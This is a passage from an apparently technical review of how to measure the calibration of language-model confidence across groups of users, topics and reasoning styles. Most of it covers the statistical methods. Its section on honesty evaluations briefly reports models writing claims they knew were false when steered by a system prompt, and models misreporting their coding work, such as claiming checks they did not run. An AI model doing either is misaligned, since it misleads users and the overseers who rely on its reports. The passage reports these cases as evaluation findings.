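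Guy and colleagues partly grant this objection, acknowledging that when calibration is poor, the weighting tends to suppress small groups that would otherwise have dominated the maximum. They respond that people usually fix gross errors first, after which M becomes sensitive to smaller groups. This defense applies to a developer who repairs a model in stages, but not to an evaluator who publishes one number about a finished model.

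*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) makes a moral version of the objection against an earlier rule by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies a group's disparity by its share of the data. That rule gives small groups a lower standard of fairness, and these often include the people whom fairness rules should protect. With a tolerance of 0.05, a group with less than 5% of the data has no protection, since even a disparity of 1 would pass. Under the milder square-root weighting in M, at the same tolerance and with similar confidences, only groups with less than 0.25% of the answers lose all protection.

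Himmelreich and colleagues also object that weighting by size discourages data collection, and their objection applies to M. If the evaluator in the example collects 900 more Swahili answers with the same error rate, M rises from 0.04 to 0.09, though the model hasn't changed. Someone who wanted a lower M could test fewer Swahili questions.

Removing the weights would bring back the noise. Leaving out small groups would avoid it but, as Lum and colleagues warn, could further marginalize people already underrepresented in the data. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports one measure that gives small groups little weight and another that divides each group's binned error by the group's share, so small groups count fully. The second measure is fairer to a small group with a real error, but it has the same problem with noise as any uncorrected maximum.

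Comparing groups of unequal size requires two numbers, one for the size of the error and one for the strength of the evidence for it. Tax and colleagues report both. Before any repair, the Kuiper statistic was nearly the same on their medical survey data (0.0157) and on a large employment dataset (0.0162), but the evidence of miscalibration was much weaker on the survey data (2.4σ) than on the employment data (51.7σ).

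For named groups, it is therefore better to report every group's average residual with an interval, as in the table. This makes the Swahili error clear and shows that 20 Icelandic answers are too few to establish or rule out a serious error. The evaluator should also report the Kuiper statistic and σ, because errors at different confidence levels can cancel out in the average residual.

An evaluator must also decide whether a group with a wide interval passes. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who accepts a model unless the data show that it fails some group, and a pessimist, who accepts it only if the data show that it serves every group well enough. They apply these rules to measures such as accuracy, but the rules also work for calibration. With a tolerance of ten points, Tamil passes under both rules, Swahili fails under both, and Icelandic passes only under the optimist's.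 The pessimist's rule gives an evaluator a reason to collect more Icelandic answers, because a well-calibrated group becomes more likely to pass as its interval narrows.

### Testing many groups at once

If an evaluator tests 50 separate calibrated groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each group's test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. Holm's method, which is never less powerful, compares the smallest P-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first P-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing the accuracy of language models, applies such corrections to all the comparisons, so an analyst can't correct only for the ones that look interesting.

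M. Tygert gives a P-value for the Kuiper statistic of one group chosen in advance, with a 5% threshold of 2.5σ. The largest of 50 such statistics has a different distribution, even if the model is calibrated in every group. The table is calculated from the single-group formula, assuming that the groups don't overlap and are large enough for the formula to hold.

| Calibrated groups | Typical largest Kuiper statistic, in σ | 5% threshold for the largest, in σ |
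|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

This largest value is M divided by σ₀. After isotonic regression, it was about 6.1 for all of California, so real miscalibration remained in at least one group. In a separate analysis of Orange County, it was 4.5, barely above the threshold. The worst group there depended partly on random sampling weights and on whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about a telephone, so chance is a plausible explanation for the result.

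Overlapping groups share answers, so their statistics tend to rise and fall together and the thresholds in the table are too strict. Consistency resampling, which simulates a calibrated model, gives the right threshold for overlapping groups, as it does for a single group. In each simulation, the evaluator keeps the group memberships fixed, gives each answer the same simulated mark in every group that contains it, and records the largest Kuiper statistic in units of σ. The threshold is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed.

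Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use resampling to bound every group's error at once. Resampling fails for the maximum across groups if it isn't corrected for group size, because estimates from tiny groups are too erratic. A single margin wide enough for the smallest group would also be needlessly wide for the largest. They therefore scale the margin to the size of the group. In their simulations, bounds that should have held for all groups 90% of the time did so in 88–91% of trials with 1,600 observations in total, but in only 81–87% with 100 or 200, so small audits need some extra caution.

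Bootstrap intervals for a single measure of the spread between groups can be badly wrong. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%. Ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, because resampling adds a second source of noise. Correcting for both sources raised the coverage to 99.7%.

Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate of good performance worse than a false warning. For warnings, they settle for limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. With 50 groups, for example, the Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the P-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.10 × k/50. Flagging the k groups with the smallest P-values keeps the rate at or below 10%. Their proof covers groups that don't overlap, and overlapping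 groups if the measured outcome is 0 or 1. It doesn't cover residuals in overlapping groups, though they expect the method to work more widely.

### How many answers each group needs

To detect an average gap of δ between accuracy and confidence, a group needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · p(1 − p) / δ²

answers. Here z₁ depends on the permitted rate of false alarms and z₂ on the power, which is the chance of detecting the gap. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. With accuracy near 80%, a five-point gap requires

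n = 2.80² × 0.16 / 0.05² ≈ 500.

For 50 groups, the Bonferroni correction raises z₁ to 3.29 and n to about 1,100.

| Gap to detect | One group | Each of 50 groups | Each of 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 130 | 270 | 380 |
| 5 points | 500 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 6,800 | 9,600 |

With the correction, going from 50 groups to 1,000 raises the number of answers needed per group by only about 40%. The total grows mainly because every group needs its own answers. Detecting five-point gaps in 50 separate groups takes about 55,000 answers. Overlapping groups require fewer, since an answer to a medical question in Swahili counts toward both the medical group and the Swahili group. With only 100 answers per group, the smallest gap that an evaluator can detect with 80% power is about 11 points when testing one group and 17 points for each group when testing 50.

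These figures are for the average residual. The Kuiper test also detects errors confined to part of the confidence range, but its thresholds are higher, so detecting a constant five-point gap takes more answers, at most about 710 for one group and 1,300 per group for 50 groups. Showing that a group is well calibrated takes a similar number. A perfectly calibrated group needs about 670 answers for an 80% chance that its 95% interval lies entirely within five points of zero.

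All these numbers assume independent answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, an evaluator needs four times as many answers. The formula also shows why sampling in proportion to use is a poor design for comparing groups. If 1% of users write in Swahili, a proportional sample of 10,000 contains 100 Swahili answers, and the evaluator would need 400 more to detect a five-point gap in Swahili alone.

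### Comparing groups at the same confidence

Separate intervals show how far each group is from calibration, but not whether the same confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in two groups, since a model may use different confidences in each. For example, a model that gives only two confidences, 0.6 and 0.9, may mostly give 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other.

| Group | Share of answers at 0.6 | Residual at 0.6 | Share of answers at 0.9 | Residual at 0.9 | Overall residual |
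|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 0 | 90% | −0.10 | −0.090 |
| Swahili | 80% | −0.03 | 20% | −0.12 | −0.048 |

The model is more overconfident in Swahili at both confidence levels, yet its overall error is smaller there because it rarely assigns a confidence of 0.9. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining the data reverses a comparison. Both results are correct. The overall residual measures the average error a Swahili speaker encounters, while the comparison at equal confidence shows how much less often answers given at 0.9 are correct in Swahili.

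To compare a group with the full population, Tygert computes the cumulative difference by subtracting from each mark the accuracy of answers from all groups at that confidence, rather than the confidence itself. If confidences rarely repeat, the analyst averages over the answers closest in confidence. The slope of the curve is the group's accuracy minus the pooled accuracy at the same confidence. The usual formula for the noise scale works with the pooled accuracy in place of the confidence if the group is a small part of the population and there are many pooled answers near each of its confidences.

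A model that is equally overconfident in every group also produces a flat curve, so a flat curve does not show that the group is well calibrated. Comparing the group with the full population also understates how far it differs from the other groups, because the population includes the group itself. If the group supplies a share w of the answers at some confidence, its deviation from the pooled accuracy is 1 − w times its difference from the rest. In the first example of history and medicine, each topic was 10 points from the pooled accuracy but 20 points from the other topic.

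Comparing two groups directly avoids the dilution. *A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations* covers the case where no two answers have the same confidence. The method sorts the answers from both groups together by confidence and splits the sequence wherever the group changes. It then compares each block's average correctness with that of the neighboring blocks, which come from the other group, and adds up the differences.

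The curve can show a difference that changes direction, which a single average would obscure. Tygert (2024), in *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index*, used health survey data from 396,326 Americans to compare people who had taken an HIV test with those who had not. Kidney disease was more common among tested people at a body mass index above 25, but less common below 20.

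Tygert breaks ties at random in this kind of comparison, so the result varies a little from run to run. For stated confidences it is simpler to compare accuracies at each value that both groups use and take a weighted average,

difference = Σ wₚ · (accuracy of group 1 at p − accuracy of group 2 at p),

with weights wₚ that add up to 1 and don't depend on which answers were correct. The evaluator should also report the answers at values that only one group uses, since this comparison leaves them out.

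Detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes about 1,000 answers from each, because both accuracies are uncertain. Fifty groups also form 1,225 pairs, each needing its own test. A more practical approach is to compare each group with the full population first, then examine particular pairs, preferably on new answers.

### Asking the same questions for different users

If the groups differ only in who is asking, an evaluator can give the model the same questions under different descriptions of the user, such as a nurse and a schoolchild. Differences in topic and difficulty then cannot explain the result. For each question i, the evaluator computes

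dᵢ = (yᵢ − pᵢ under description A) − (yᵢ − pᵢ under description B).

A negative average means that the model is more overconfident, or less underconfident, under description A. The evaluator can also average the changes in correctness and in confidence separately to see which one changed. The model might give the schoolchild worse answers with the same confidence, or equally good answers with more confidence, and these problems need different fixes.

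Pairing greatly reduces the noise when the model tends to get the same questions right under both descriptions. If the residuals have correlation r, the variance of dᵢ is about 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). With accuracy near 80% and r = 0.8, detecting a five-point difference takes about 200 questions, each asked under both descriptions. Without pairing, it would take about 1,000 questions per description. If the model states the same confidence both times, a correlation of 0.8 means switching descriptions changes whether the answer is correct on about 6% of questions.

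*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such question-level differences for comparing two models, and the same reasoning applies to comparing two descriptions. If the evaluator also paraphrases each question, any resampling should draw whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

The average of dᵢ can still be zero if a description increases overconfidence on hard questions and reduces it on easy ones. Kloumann, Korevaar and colleagues (2023), in *Cumulative differences between paired samples*, avoid this cancellation by plotting a running total of the differences, ordered by a quantity that both members of a pair share. The noise scale of the curve is (1/n)·√(Σ dᵢ²). A model may state different confidences under the two descriptions, so neither confidence can serve as the shared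 quantity. The evaluator could instead sort the questions by the confidence the model states when the prompt doesn't describe the user.

An evaluator can check the test by running the same description twice. Any difference between the runs is noise, so the test should find a significant difference no more often than its false alarm rate. Even a reliable result applies only to the descriptions in the prompts. Real nurses and schoolchildren ask different questions in different words, so measuring the model's calibration for them also requires questions they actually ask.

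## Groups named in advance and groups found in the data

An evaluator can define groups by topic, language or kind of user before seeing any results, or search the graded answers for groups where confidence and accuracy differ.

### Why the list matters

Named groups are easier to justify because people don't need statistical evidence to care whether a model is overconfident on medical questions or with Swahili speakers. Fedorova and colleagues call such groups "externally important", because calibration on them is required whether or not they help predict which answers are wrong. Named groups also stay the same across models, so readers can compare results. If the evaluator fixed the groups before seeing any marks, the test needs correcting only for the number of groups.

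A model's errors may not follow groups named in advance. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, imagine a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, but whose wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. Grouping the questions by school subject would spread these errors over physics, cookery and sport, with perhaps a small gap between confidence and accuracy in each. A search for what the wrong answers have in common could find the whole set.

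### Traits without natural boundaries

Even a group named in advance can have arbitrary boundaries if it is based on a continuous trait, such as a user's age or the length of a question. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.8, and its accuracy falls steadily from 90% for users aged 20 to 70% for users aged 80, with equally many users at each age. The measured gaps between confidence and accuracy then depend on how the evaluator divides the ages into groups.

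| Age groups | Accuracy minus confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| 20–50 and 50–80 | +5 and −5 |
| 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80 | +6.7, 0 and −6.7 |
| 35–65 and everyone else | 0 and 0 |

Age groups are bins, and they have the same faults as bins of confidence.

Variable-based calibration avoids the cuts. Kelly and Smyth (2023), who introduced the term in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compare accuracy and confidence as a function of the trait V itself:

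gap(v) = E[ y − p | V = v ].

They found that classifiers with almost no ECE could still have large errors that varied with a feature of the data. An analyst can estimate the gap by drawing a smooth curve through the residuals, but then has to choose how smooth to make it. The cumulative difference avoids that choice. The analyst sorts the answers by age instead of by confidence and adds up the residuals as before, reading the curve only after the last answer at each age. The curve's slope at each age is the average residual at that age, and the noise scale σ stays the same because it doesn't depend on the order of the answers. In the example, the curve rises to 0.025 at age 50 and returns to zero at 80. With 1,600 answers, 0.025 is 2.5σ, the 5% threshold.

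The gap at each age is an average over all confidences. If a model is overconfident for 70-year-olds when its confidence is 0.9 and underconfident for them when it is 0.6, the two errors can cancel. If the model states its confidences, the evaluator can reduce this problem by drawing a separate curve for each common value. A bigger limitation is that answers can be sorted by only one trait at a time, while miscalibration may depend on a combination of traits.

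### How a search invents groups

Suppose a program examines 1,000 separate groups of 100 answers from a calibrated model that always states 0.8. The average residual in each group has a standard deviation of four percentage points, and the one furthest from zero is typically off by about 14 points. The program will therefore report a group in which the model was right about 66% or 94% of the time. On new answers from that group, the expected gap is zero. A more flexible search finds larger false gaps, and one that could group answers in any way would pick out just the wrong ones.

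Guy and colleagues form their groups by splitting the data on randomly chosen features, without looking at which predictions were right, so the simulated threshold for the largest statistic remains valid. But random splits find a particular fault only by luck, and the groups may mean nothing to a reader. For example, the worst group in Orange County depended partly on random sampling weights.

A search that uses the marks can go straight to the errors, but it then needs other answers to test what it finds. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, test for strong calibration, meaning calibration in every group that the available features can describe. Their basic procedure splits the data:

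1. On one part, train several models to predict the residual from the features.
2. Sort the held-out cases by their predicted residuals.
3. Go through the held-out cases in this order and look for a point where the relation between predicted and actual residuals changes.
4. Compare the largest change with what chance would produce.

This resembles a cumulative difference plot sorted by predicted residual instead of confidence. Suppose a model assigns 0.8 confidence to each of 1,000 held-out answers and gets 800 right, but only 50 of the 100 answers in one group. If the first step learned to recognize that group, those 100 answers come first and the curve falls by 0.03 over them, whereas noise would typically move it by only about 0.004. If the first step learned nothing real, the order is arbitrary and the curve behaves like a random walk. The analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand where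 the group ends, because the test covers every cut-off.

Feng and colleagues also developed a version with cross-validation, which uses the data more efficiently. In an audit of a model that predicts deaths, this version had more than twice the power of existing methods. They did not test language models, but the procedure requires only confidences, marks and features.

Checking a small group requires holding out many answers. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 500 answers from the group, so if the group contains 5% of all answers, the evaluator must hold out about 10,000. The evaluator should also keep all answers to the same prompt on one side of the split. Otherwise, the search may flag a group because of a particular hard prompt, and held-out answers to that prompt may then appear to confirm the result.

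### A learned map of over- and underconfidence

The broadest search on language models so far is by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*. They estimate the expected residual for each question by averaging the residuals of similar questions:

estimate(x) = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp( −dᵢ² / h² ).

Here rᵢ is the residual of training answer i, dᵢ is its distance from question x, and h sets how far the average reaches. A small neural network maps the language model's internal representation of each prompt to a point in a new space, where the distances are measured. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train this network to maximize the squared estimates. This pulls overconfident answers together and separates them from underconfident ones, so that their residuals stop canceling.

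Training penalizes any answer whose neighbors have a total weight below 20. Otherwise, the network could place every answer far from all the others, and each estimate would just be that answer's own residual. In a simulation with three clusters of opposite or zero error, the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true gaps, although a pooled reliability diagram looked nearly perfect.

The main study covered 12 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations. Three of the four datasets were multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the medical set MedMCQA), and the score was the probability of the chosen option. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of responses and records which one a person preferred. For each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the study used 80% of the answers to train the map, 10% to choose its settings and 10% to test it. Answers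 with an estimate below −0.05 formed an overconfident region, and those above 0.05 formed an underconfident one.

Large hidden errors appeared in 18 of the 48 pairs, where the SmoothECE of the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than that of all test answers together. The largest gaps were 0.132 for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF and 0.124 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. When the cut-off for the regions was changed from 0.05 to values between 0.01 and 0.15, the count stayed between 14 and 20.

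The size of the regions is less certain, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worst regions in the 18 pairs held 41% of the test answers on average, but the sizes they list for the same pairs average about 26%. The listed sizes range from 0.7% to 48.3%. The smallest region, for Gemma-3-1b on MMLU-Pro, holds about eight answers, so its gap of 0.110 could easily be due to chance.

Seven of the 18 pairs come from HH-RLHF, where "overconfident" has an unusual meaning because the score is the probability that a person prefers the first response. If a model is uniformly overconfident in whichever response it rates higher, its scores will be too high when that is the first response and too low when it is the second, which would look like two opposite regions. This wouldn't by itself create a gap of the kind counted above, because it would also show up in the pooled SmoothECE, but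 it makes the two regions harder to interpret.

### Shuffled marks and repeated runs

To check whether the search was finding regions that did not exist, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the marks in the training and validation data, left the test marks unchanged, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. They also reran it on the unshuffled data with different random seeds, which change the network's starting point and how it trains. They ran both checks on six pairs, chosen because the first results had shown moderate or high variation.

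| Dataset and model | Gap, real marks | Average gap, shuffled marks | Correlation of estimates between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 | 0.96 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.87 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.81 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.95 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.84 |

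The real gap was larger than the gap with shuffled marks in all six pairs, which is good evidence that the search found more than noise in those pairs. But for Qwen3-8B, the average gap with shuffled marks was above 0.06, the threshold used to count the 18 pairs. A gap of that size is therefore weak evidence by itself, and most of the 18 pairs were not tested with shuffled marks.

Shuffling all the marks also removes the link between confidence and accuracy. An answer with a confidence of 0.9 is then right no more often than one with a confidence of 0.3, so the shuffled data are badly overconfident at high values and underconfident at low ones. A search can find large gaps in such data by selecting answers on their confidence alone. This may explain some of the larger shuffled gaps, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute to random fluctuations. It would be better to shuffle marks only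 among answers with the same confidence, which preserves the accuracy at each confidence and removes only the connection between marks and questions. This method suits stated confidences well because so many answers share a value.

Errors that depend only on the score could also contribute to the real gaps. Isotonic regression can test this because it corrects only such errors. In the miscalibrated regions, it reduced SmoothECE less consistently than a correction based on the map, and it often worsened calibration for answers that were already well calibrated. At least part of the error therefore depended on the question.

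Agreement between seeds rules out a fluke of a single training run, but a quirk of the training answers would reappear in every run. Repeating the search on a fresh sample of questions would be a stronger test.

The map also doesn't describe the regions it finds. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, each region mixed many subjects, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't explain why the model was miscalibrated there. An evaluator could use such a region to correct scores, but couldn't tell users which questions to be careful with.

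### Counting prompts instead of answers

Evaluators often sample several answers to each prompt, and these tend to share mistakes. The audit in RADAR, the framework of Dey and colleagues, takes this into account. The analyst first describes each answer by a list of features, such as its topic and length. For each prompt j, the analyst multiplies each answer's residual by its features and averages the results over the answers to that prompt, which gives a vector aⱼ. With J prompts, the test statistic is

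T = ( 1 / (J(J − 1)) ) · Σ aⱼ · aₗ, summed over all pairs of different prompts j and l.

The product aⱼ · aₗ is positive when answers with similar features err in the same direction. A kernel, a general measure of similarity between two answers, can replace the list of features. Like debiased squared ECE, the statistic T leaves out the product of each residual with itself. It also leaves out products of answers to the same prompt, which would be positive on average even for a calibrated model if those answers succeed and fail together. To estimate how large T gets by chance, the analyst subtracts the average prompt vector from each prompt vector, multiplies each result by a random number and recomputes T, here 1,999 times.

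If each prompt had eight answers whose residuals had a correlation of 0.8, a test at the 5% level that treated every answer as independent would find a nonexistent difference between two groups about 45% of the time. The corresponding test in RADAR made this error in 5.7% of 2,000 simulations with these settings.

Dey and colleagues also simulated how not knowing the group reduces an evaluator's ability to detect miscalibration. Their simulated model gives only two confidences, 0.35 and 0.65. At each one, it is underconfident by five percentage points in half of the population and overconfident by five in the other half. The table shows how often each test detected a problem, with one answer per prompt.

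| Prompts in audit | Confidence only | The two groups, named | Each group at each confidence | Pattern learned from 500 other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% | 19.4% | 12.7% | 14.8% |
| 500 | 5.4% | 65.4% | 44.5% | 46.8% |
| 2,000 | 5.8% | 99.8% | 97.9% | 88.8% |

The test that used only confidence never detected miscalibration more often than its false alarm rate. Naming the right groups gave the most power at every size, while the learned pattern required 500 additional marked answers and still did worse. This supports naming groups when there is a good reason to suspect them. But an evaluator who named the wrong groups would have detected nothing, and the simulated search covered only four combinations, far fewer than a real one would.

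Dey and colleagues audited likelihood-based scores for real answers after recalibrating the scores in a way that kept their order. The test that used features of the answers rejected calibration in all 30 sets of results, the test that used groups from the metadata in 19, and the test that used confidence alone in seven. These tests rely on large-sample approximations. More conservative tests, which are valid at any sample size, did not reject calibration in any of the sets.

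A second audit used decision trees to search for groups, and corrected a group only if separate audit data confirmed the error. Seven of 300 attempts led to a correction. All seven corrections lowered the squared error on test data, by 0.025 to 0.059, and all seven groups depended on answer length.

One of these groups contained 510 test answers from a Qwen model to 179 prompts. The mean confidence was 92%, but only 1.2% of the answers were right. Dey and colleagues inspected 20 of the long answers and found that every one had hit the limit of 1,024 tokens before giving a final result. Selecting the answers with exactly 1,024 tokens produced almost the same group, with 498 answers instead of 510.

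The test set-up is as much at fault as the confidence, since the model could not finish. Still, an ordinary list of topics or languages would not have included this group. Once the researchers understood the group, they could define it with a simple rule instead of the decision tree and test it like any named group. In an audit sample with one answer for each of 572 prompts, the rule selected 32 prompts, and the P-value for their error was 0.014.

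The same kind of search found nothing in 1,440 audits of another score, but each audit had only 75 to 100 prompts. In the simulation above, 100 prompts were too few to detect five-point errors reliably even when the groups were known.

### Groups drawn from written reasoning

The groups that Fedorova and colleagues take from a model's written reasoning fall between groups named in advance and groups found in the data. People choose the features, but the features describe how the model reached its answer rather than who asked or the topic. Ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning define the groups, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, treats several answers as plausible, corrects an earlier claim or checks a step independently. A second model, Gemma4-31B, answers these questions. It receives only the reasoning, without the original question, the score or the mark, so it can't sort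 answers by whether they were right.

The score was Qwen3-8B's token probability for "True" when the model was asked whether its own answer was correct, after a repair. In the computer-security example, the answers whose reasoning had weighed several options were right 50.0% of the time and the rest 90.6%, but the groups have just 34 and 53 answers. The difference is about 4.2 standard errors. With 39 topics, ten questions and ten ranges of confidence, there are up to 3,900 such comparisons, and chance alone would typically produce a largest difference of about 3.7 standard errors. The example is therefore suggestive, but much less conclusive than if someone had chosen that comparison in advance.

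The results on all held-out answers are stronger evidence. Fedorova and colleagues applied a multicalibration repair using topic groups, reasoning groups, or both. The table shows the Brier scores (lower is better).

| Questions | Topics only | Reasoning only | Both | Reduction from adding reasoning to topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 11.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 15.0% |
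| TriviaQA | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 | 12.4% |
| PopQA | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 4.5% |

On three of the four sets, the reasoning groups alone did better than the topics. Adding them to the topics helped the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, but did not consistently improve calibration on the topics. The worst topic's squared error fell slightly on two sets and rose slightly on the other two, and all four changes were within the margin of error.

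The size of the gain depends on which model reads the reasoning. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions, the Brier score on MMLU fell only from 0.127 to 0.124. To compare models on these groups, an evaluator would need access to every model's reasoning and have to use the same reader for each.

Reasoning groups also transferred better to new kinds of question. Fedorova and colleagues fitted each repair on one dataset and tested it on the other three, and adding reasoning groups to topics lowered the Brier score in all 12 cases. A repair fitted on MMLU and applied to TriviaQA gave a Brier score of 0.272 with topics alone and 0.184 with reasoning alone, compared with 0.294 without repair. But a reasoning-only repair fitted on PopQA, where Qwen3-8B got 21% of questions right, slightly raised the Brier score on MMLU, where the model got 83% right, from 0.233 to 0.240.

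None of these searches used confidence expressed in words. The ten questions would apply to it unchanged, and could show, for example, whether a model's response to the user still states 95% confidence when its reasoning goes back and forth between two answers.

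## What honesty evaluations report and what their metrics reward

Calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, while honesty compares that stated confidence with the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model is right on 70% of medical questions and states 90% confidence. If its own estimate is also 90%, the statement is sincere but the estimate is wrong. If its own estimate is 70% and it states 90% to please the user, the statement is dishonest. The residuals are the same in both cases. A third model, which is right 70% of the time but estimates 90%, would be calibrated but insincere if it stated 70% only because its developer instructed it to.

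Calibration measures use only confidences, marks and sometimes groups, so none can tell these models apart. Finding that a model is more overconfident on some topics than on others doesn't distinguish them either. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, and the simplest explanation involves no motive. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

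### Evidence that a model misstates its own view

To show dishonesty, an evaluator needs a second measurement of what the model considers likely, taken in a setting where the model has less reason to misstate it. MASK, a public test, does this by recording a model's belief and then checking whether the model contradicts that belief when a user or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) pushes it to.

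Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate on MASK than other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview. It was more willing to write false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt steered it to do so. Its written reasoning, in which it recognized such claims as false, is direct evidence that its statements differed from its beliefs. It went along partly because it judged the request to be "low-harm".

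The same design would work for confidence. An evaluator could ask for a probability in a neutral setting, then ask again about the same answer after the user says which result they hope for. A large shift would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a model may reasonably treat a user's opinion as evidence. Shifts that depend on who gave the answer are harder to justify. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, though even this could be a sincere bias.

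Whether a model answers or skips a question can also indicate how confident it is. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, a model maximizing its score should skip any question it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Skipping a question is therefore inconsistent with stating 90% confidence in the answer. Evaluators can use paired prompts to compare a model's behavior across kinds of user.

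Token probabilities are a weaker second measure of a model's confidence. A model may write 95% when the probability of its chosen option is 0.7, but it may not have access to that probability when it writes the number. The mismatch may therefore reflect a lack of self-knowledge rather than dishonesty.

### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They present their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The earlier GPT-4 report did document how training on human feedback affects calibration. The Google models in the review, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model Gemma 3, both predate Gemini 4.

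Newer system cards have sections on hallucination and honesty, but their tests mostly count errors and false statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of factual accuracy and deception, none of which requires the model to state a probability. The accuracy test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to errors, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary user encounters one. The deception tests look for misleading reports about the model's own work, such as claiming to have run a check that it didn't. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

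The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This conclusion came from an exercise in which teams used the model for scientific work. It concerns the quality of the model's advice and doesn't compare stated confidence with accuracy.

Anthropic's September card comes closer to confidence with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall on 41 topics. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns

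p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, so it should answer only when p is above 0.5. This is better than plain accuracy, which gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same zero and therefore always rewards guessing. But it tests only whether the model can tell which side of 50% it is on. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure should both answer, and the score doesn't record the difference.

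Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5, with more right answers, more wrong answers and fewer abstentions. A model could score 0.57 by answering 57% of questions correctly and skipping the rest, or by answering 78.5% correctly and 21.5% incorrectly. Two such models would differ greatly in reliability, so readers need the breakdown that Anthropic publishes beside the score.

Two well-known benchmarks do ask models to state their confidence. SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 test of short factual questions, plots accuracy against stated confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 set of expert-written questions, reports the square root of the average squared gap between the two. Its scoring code sorts the answers by confidence and puts 100 in each bin. At that size, a calibrated model with confidences near 0.8 would show an error of about four percentage points from noise alone. A subject with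 100 questions would have a single bin, in which overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Anthropic's card lists this exam under agentic search, as a test of capability.

### What a constant confidence earns

A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, apart from sampling noise. Group tests detect this if the model's accuracy differs between groups, as in the first example of history and medicine. But a model that states its accuracy for each group, 0.9 on every history question and 0.7 on every medical one, passes every calibration test on those two groups, whether the test uses bins, cumulative differences or multicalibration. A reader still can't tell which medical answers to check, because they all have the same stated confidence.

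A second model also gets 350 of 500 medical questions right. It states a confidence of 0.96 on half of them and is right on 96% of those, and states 0.44 on the rest and is right on 44%. Both models have an ECE of zero on medicine, but the second is far more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference, at 0.21 for the first model and 0.14 for the second.

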